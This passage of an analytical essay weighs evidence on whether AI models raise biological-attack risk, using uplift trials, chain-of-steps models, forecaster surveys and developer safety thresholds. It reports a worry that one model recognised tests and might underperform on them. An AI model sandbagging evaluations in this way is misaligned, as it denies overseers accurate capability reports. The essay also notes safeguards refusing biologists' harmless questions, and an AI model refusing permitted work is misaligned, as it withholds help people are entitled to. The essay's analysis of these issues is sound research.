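A trial might detect the fivefold rise in success, but not the doubling of attempts. The starting number of attempts matters just as much. If only five people a decade make a serious attempt, the same fivefold uplift raises the expected number of attacks per decade from 0.005 to 0.025, or one every 400 years. Nobody knows whether five or 100 is closer to the true number.

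Trials also cover only some of the steps in an attack. Suppose the 0.1 percent is the product of a 10 percent chance of success at each of three steps: completing the laboratory work, staying undetected, and causing large-scale harm. If AI raises only the first chance to 50 percent, the overall chance rises fivefold, as in the table. Perfect help with the laboratory work could raise it at most tenfold, because the chance of completing that step can't exceed 100 percent.

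A link that AI doesn't help with can cancel the whole gain. If closer policing cuts the chance of staying undetected from 10 percent to 2 percent, the expected number of attacks falls back to 0.1. The gain could also disappear without any change in policing, because the extra people who get through the laboratory work with AI may be careless beginners, nearly all of whom get caught afterwards. Five times as many people would then reach the next link, but hardly any more would get past it.

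Small gains can also multiply into a large one. If AI increased both the number of attempts and the chance of success at each of the three links by half, the expected number of attacks would rise about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). That is as bad as the fivefold gain at a single link, but much harder to notice. With success rates as low as those in the Cambridge trial, a study of that size would probably miss an increase of one half at the only link it tested.

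Uplift is also a comparison, so it doesn't show how many people succeed. A risk ratio of 1 could mean that 5 percent of each group managed the task or that 90 percent did. Planned Obsolescence's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* considers the case where both groups do well. That would be bad news, but safeguards on AI models would probably not be the way to reduce the danger, since people could manage without the models.

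### Whose chances improve

The product treats all attempts alike, although a trained team has a better chance than a curious teenager. Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 paper, *Who Should We Fear More*, uses a model to work out which kind of actor matters more. Each actor has a level of "power", roughly skill, money and organisation combined. Power follows a power law, so a few actors have a great deal and very many have little. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve as power increases. It is close to zero for weak actors, then rises steeply, then levels off near certainty for strong ones.

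If the steps are independent and equally hard, an actor who passes each with probability s passes all N of them with probability sᴺ. When s is small, this is close to zero after only a few steps. Sandberg and Nelson therefore found that if an attack did happen, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the number of steps matters so much. Imagine 10,000 weak actors who each have a 10 percent chance at every step, and ten strong ones who have a 90 percent chance. If all of them tried, the expected number of successes would be:

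| Steps in the chain | Weak actors | Strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

With five steps, the ten strong actors account for nearly all the successes, but with three, the weak actors account for most of them. This is because removing two steps multiplies the weak actors' successes by a hundred and increases the strong actors' by only about a quarter.

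So it matters whether AI improves the odds at a step or takes the step over. An automated laboratory that did a beginner's bench work would be closer to removing steps, while a chatbot that explains a failed experiment only improves the odds. The model's conclusion fits the 2001 anthrax letters if the official account is right, but that is one case. The shapes of the curves are assumptions, and the model covers only who could succeed if they tried. Strong actors may have less reason to try, or more to lose.

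### Two opposite mistakes

Information from a model affects only some of the steps needed to carry out an attack. Concluding that an attack must be close because a model outscored virologists on a test repeats the mistake that Kurzweil and Joy made in 2005 about a published genetic sequence.

High scores have also become less informative as they have become common. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at the biological tests of eight AI developers and found that models had reached or were approaching the top score on most of the public benchmarks. Like SecureBio, Ho and Berg find a low score reassuring but a high one "highly ambiguous". If models would score 90 percent whether or not they help beginners in a laboratory, that score can't show whether a new model helps them.

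The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of lasting safety. If AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like the one in Cambridge would miss the effect 64 percent of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would find nothing significant about 95 percent of the time. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling about a 40 percent chance after a non-significant result (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40).

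That calculation uses only the result's lack of statistical significance. The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, which is a little more evidence against a doubling, but it did better on most of the individual tasks, which is evidence in favor of one. The study tested models from mid-2025, so its result is much weaker evidence about the models people use now.

### Putting estimates into the chain

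Righetti's model for GovAI multiplies estimates instead of invented numbers. Its six parameters are how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could do the laboratory work, what share the authorities would catch or stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

He then asks what would happen if AI enabled a further 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to do the laboratory work, and also helped attackers plan. In his model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor or very small group rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates of the chance. Their median was 0.1 percent without the AI help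 and 0.6 percent with it.

Part of that increase comes from an assumption about motive. Righetti assumes that science graduates would try twice as often in the AI scenario, at 0.06 per million a year instead of 0.03. No laboratory trial could confirm this. His 1 percent estimate has a range of 0.15 to 13 percent, so the lower end is the same as his central estimate without AI. The model is most useful for finding out where people disagree. Two experts who argue about whether AI is dangerous may agree on how much it helps in the laboratory and differ only over how many people would try.

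### What the experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study, instead asked people for the final number. The participants were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and then how their answer would change under various conditions. These are the experts' median answers:

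| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. Both groups thought the danger could rise several times over, and that fairly ordinary precautions would remove most of the increase. The 0.4 percent estimate applies if companies keep their most advanced models closed and well protected, and the law requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The study therefore doesn't show that AI safeguards alone would achieve the whole reduction.

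The two middle figures are odd because the experts attached slightly more risk to a model matching top virologists on a written test than to half of all non-experts being able to do the work. The gap is small enough to be noise, and such a model might also help people in other ways. But the experts seem to have made the old inference from knowledge to ability.

Most participants also misjudged the timing. They thought that AI would not match the test score of the top team of virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Internet-era forecasters made the opposite error about attacks, which they expected too early.

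The institute's later survey, by Parry and colleagues, suggests that the experts' estimate has not risen to 1.5 percent, although a model has met the condition. Its 77 forecasters answered after o3 had matched the virologists, and their median for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is loose. Still, people may say in advance that some achievement would alarm them and then not be very alarmed when it happens. It is hard to tell from the numbers whether they have learned that the achievement matters less than they thought or have just got used to it.

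The estimates also varied widely around the median of 0.3 percent. A quarter of the 77 put the chance at 0.005 percent or lower and a quarter at 1 percent or higher, a two-hundredfold difference. When 65 of them answered again after learning the result of the Cambridge trial, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The group's median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold uplift only roughly doubled the estimated risk. This makes sense if beginners account for only part of the risk. The question covered accidents as well as attacks, and AI that helps beginners would have little effect on the risk of an accident at a professional laboratory. If beginners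 accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3 percent, multiplying their share by five and leaving the rest unchanged would give exactly 0.7 percent. The forecasters probably didn't make this calculation, but their answers fit the correct view that the uplift figure applies only to beginners.

### "Clearly ruling out" the risk

AI developers have to decide what to do before anyone settles these questions. Most leading developers set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger protections for models that cross them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas that could create severe harm. A model that reaches "High" in this area gets extra safeguards, and the next level up is "Critical".

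In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It designed these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, weapons capable of mass casualties. The company called the decision "precautionary and provisional" and did not say that the model could give such help. It explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

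The 2.53-fold gain in Anthropic's planning trial was about half the fivefold gain that the company had associated with significant additional risk. Ho and Berg found this threshold confusing. People with only the internet scored 25 percent, so a fivefold gain would require a score of 125 percent, which is impossible unless the scale goes above 100.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run software for its user, as High in biology. The *ChatGPT agent* system card acknowledges that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice in this way.

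By late 2026, the question had largely shifted from whether a model might help beginners to whether it might help experts make something new. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capability. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

Some of the evidence for stopping at High is thin. Turner quotes the card's account of an exercise in which two leading pandemic scientists used a version of Astra without safeguards to look for new and dangerous ideas, and found it weak at this. But they deliberately used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone at an early stage without specialised knowledge, so the exercise is less informative about how much Astra would help an expert who knows what to ask. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for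 concerning uplift in the simulated laboratory test of Astra.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, reports that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly and that there was a little progress on the Critical ones. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve the Critical label, but isn't confident of this, and worries that the scores may understate their abilities. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test might perform below its ability. This would be a serious problem for the whole approach, because low scores have been the easiest results to interpret only on the assumption that the model performed as well as it could.

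SecureBio tested Astra independently and also found no large improvement. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with "mixed changes" compared with earlier ones. SecureBio got access on 26 October, only 22 days before the public did, which left no time for a trial like the one in Cambridge.

Anthropic's recent judgements were also close calls. In June 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5 could help people make known weapons but had not crossed its higher threshold, for new ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it decided the same about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes how heavily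 this verdict depends on labour-intensive tests with human participants.

### Enough evidence for what?

The argument for precaution doesn't require anyone to believe that an attack is likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the safeguards reduced the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.25 to 0.4 percent in a world where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. With at least 100,000 deaths in each epidemic, that is at least 850 expected deaths avoided a year. Someone who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of living in such a world should still count it as 85. On the other side are the costs of building the safeguards and the irritation of biologists whose harmless questions the model refuses to answer. (That irritation can include delayed medical research, so it isn't trivial.)

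Critics object that "we cannot rule it out" is hardly a standard of proof. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argued in December 2024 that the evidence did not support the level of concern, and quoted Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It recommended studying the whole chain from intention to harm, including access to materials and laboratories, instead of focusing mainly on the information models can provide. It also called for more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology, and warned against requiring companies to run tests that don't measure anything well.

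The objection is strong, because the worse a company's tests are, the less it can rule out, and a company that ran no tests could rule out nothing. In practice, though, a company that ran no tests might never have to address the question. When Ho and Berg did their analysis in June 2025, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk, and they had no extra obligations. Anthropic, which had looked hardest for the risk, had reported ten such tests for Opus 4 and ended up with extra obligations.

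The standard would also have justified almost any restriction in 2000, when nobody could rule out that putting biology papers online would lead to a catastrophe. Closing much of the scientific internet would have done enormous harm to research and, if skill was the barrier, prevented very little.

Defenders of precaution can reply that this example is about the burden imposed by the response. A provisional filter on a narrow set of questions, which a company can remove later, needs much less evidence than a ban on publishing a field's results. Ho and Berg take roughly this position. They found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons and thought the existing tests left out the main physical obstacles, but still considered Anthropic's decision largely justified. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* is less opposed to this position than its title suggests,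 since it says that dismissing the risk altogether "would be irresponsible".

This is a good defence of the decision in May 2025, but a measure is provisional only if some result could end it. If no affordable trial can rule the risk out, the filter is effectively permanent. Better trials could help by putting an upper limit on the plausible effect, even though they can't show that the risk is zero.

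Developers also haven't applied the standard consistently. In May 2025, Anthropic acted on the lower threshold because it couldn't clearly rule the danger out. A year later, it concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but admitted that this judgement was much less clear than before. By its earlier reasoning, that admission seems to be grounds for treating the model as if it had crossed. The difference may be sensible, since experts with a well-funded laboratory have other sources of help and stronger restrictions would affect many more legitimate scientists. But then the company is weighing the burden of restrictions against the probability of danger, and outsiders can't check its reasoning unless it says roughly what probability it has in mind.
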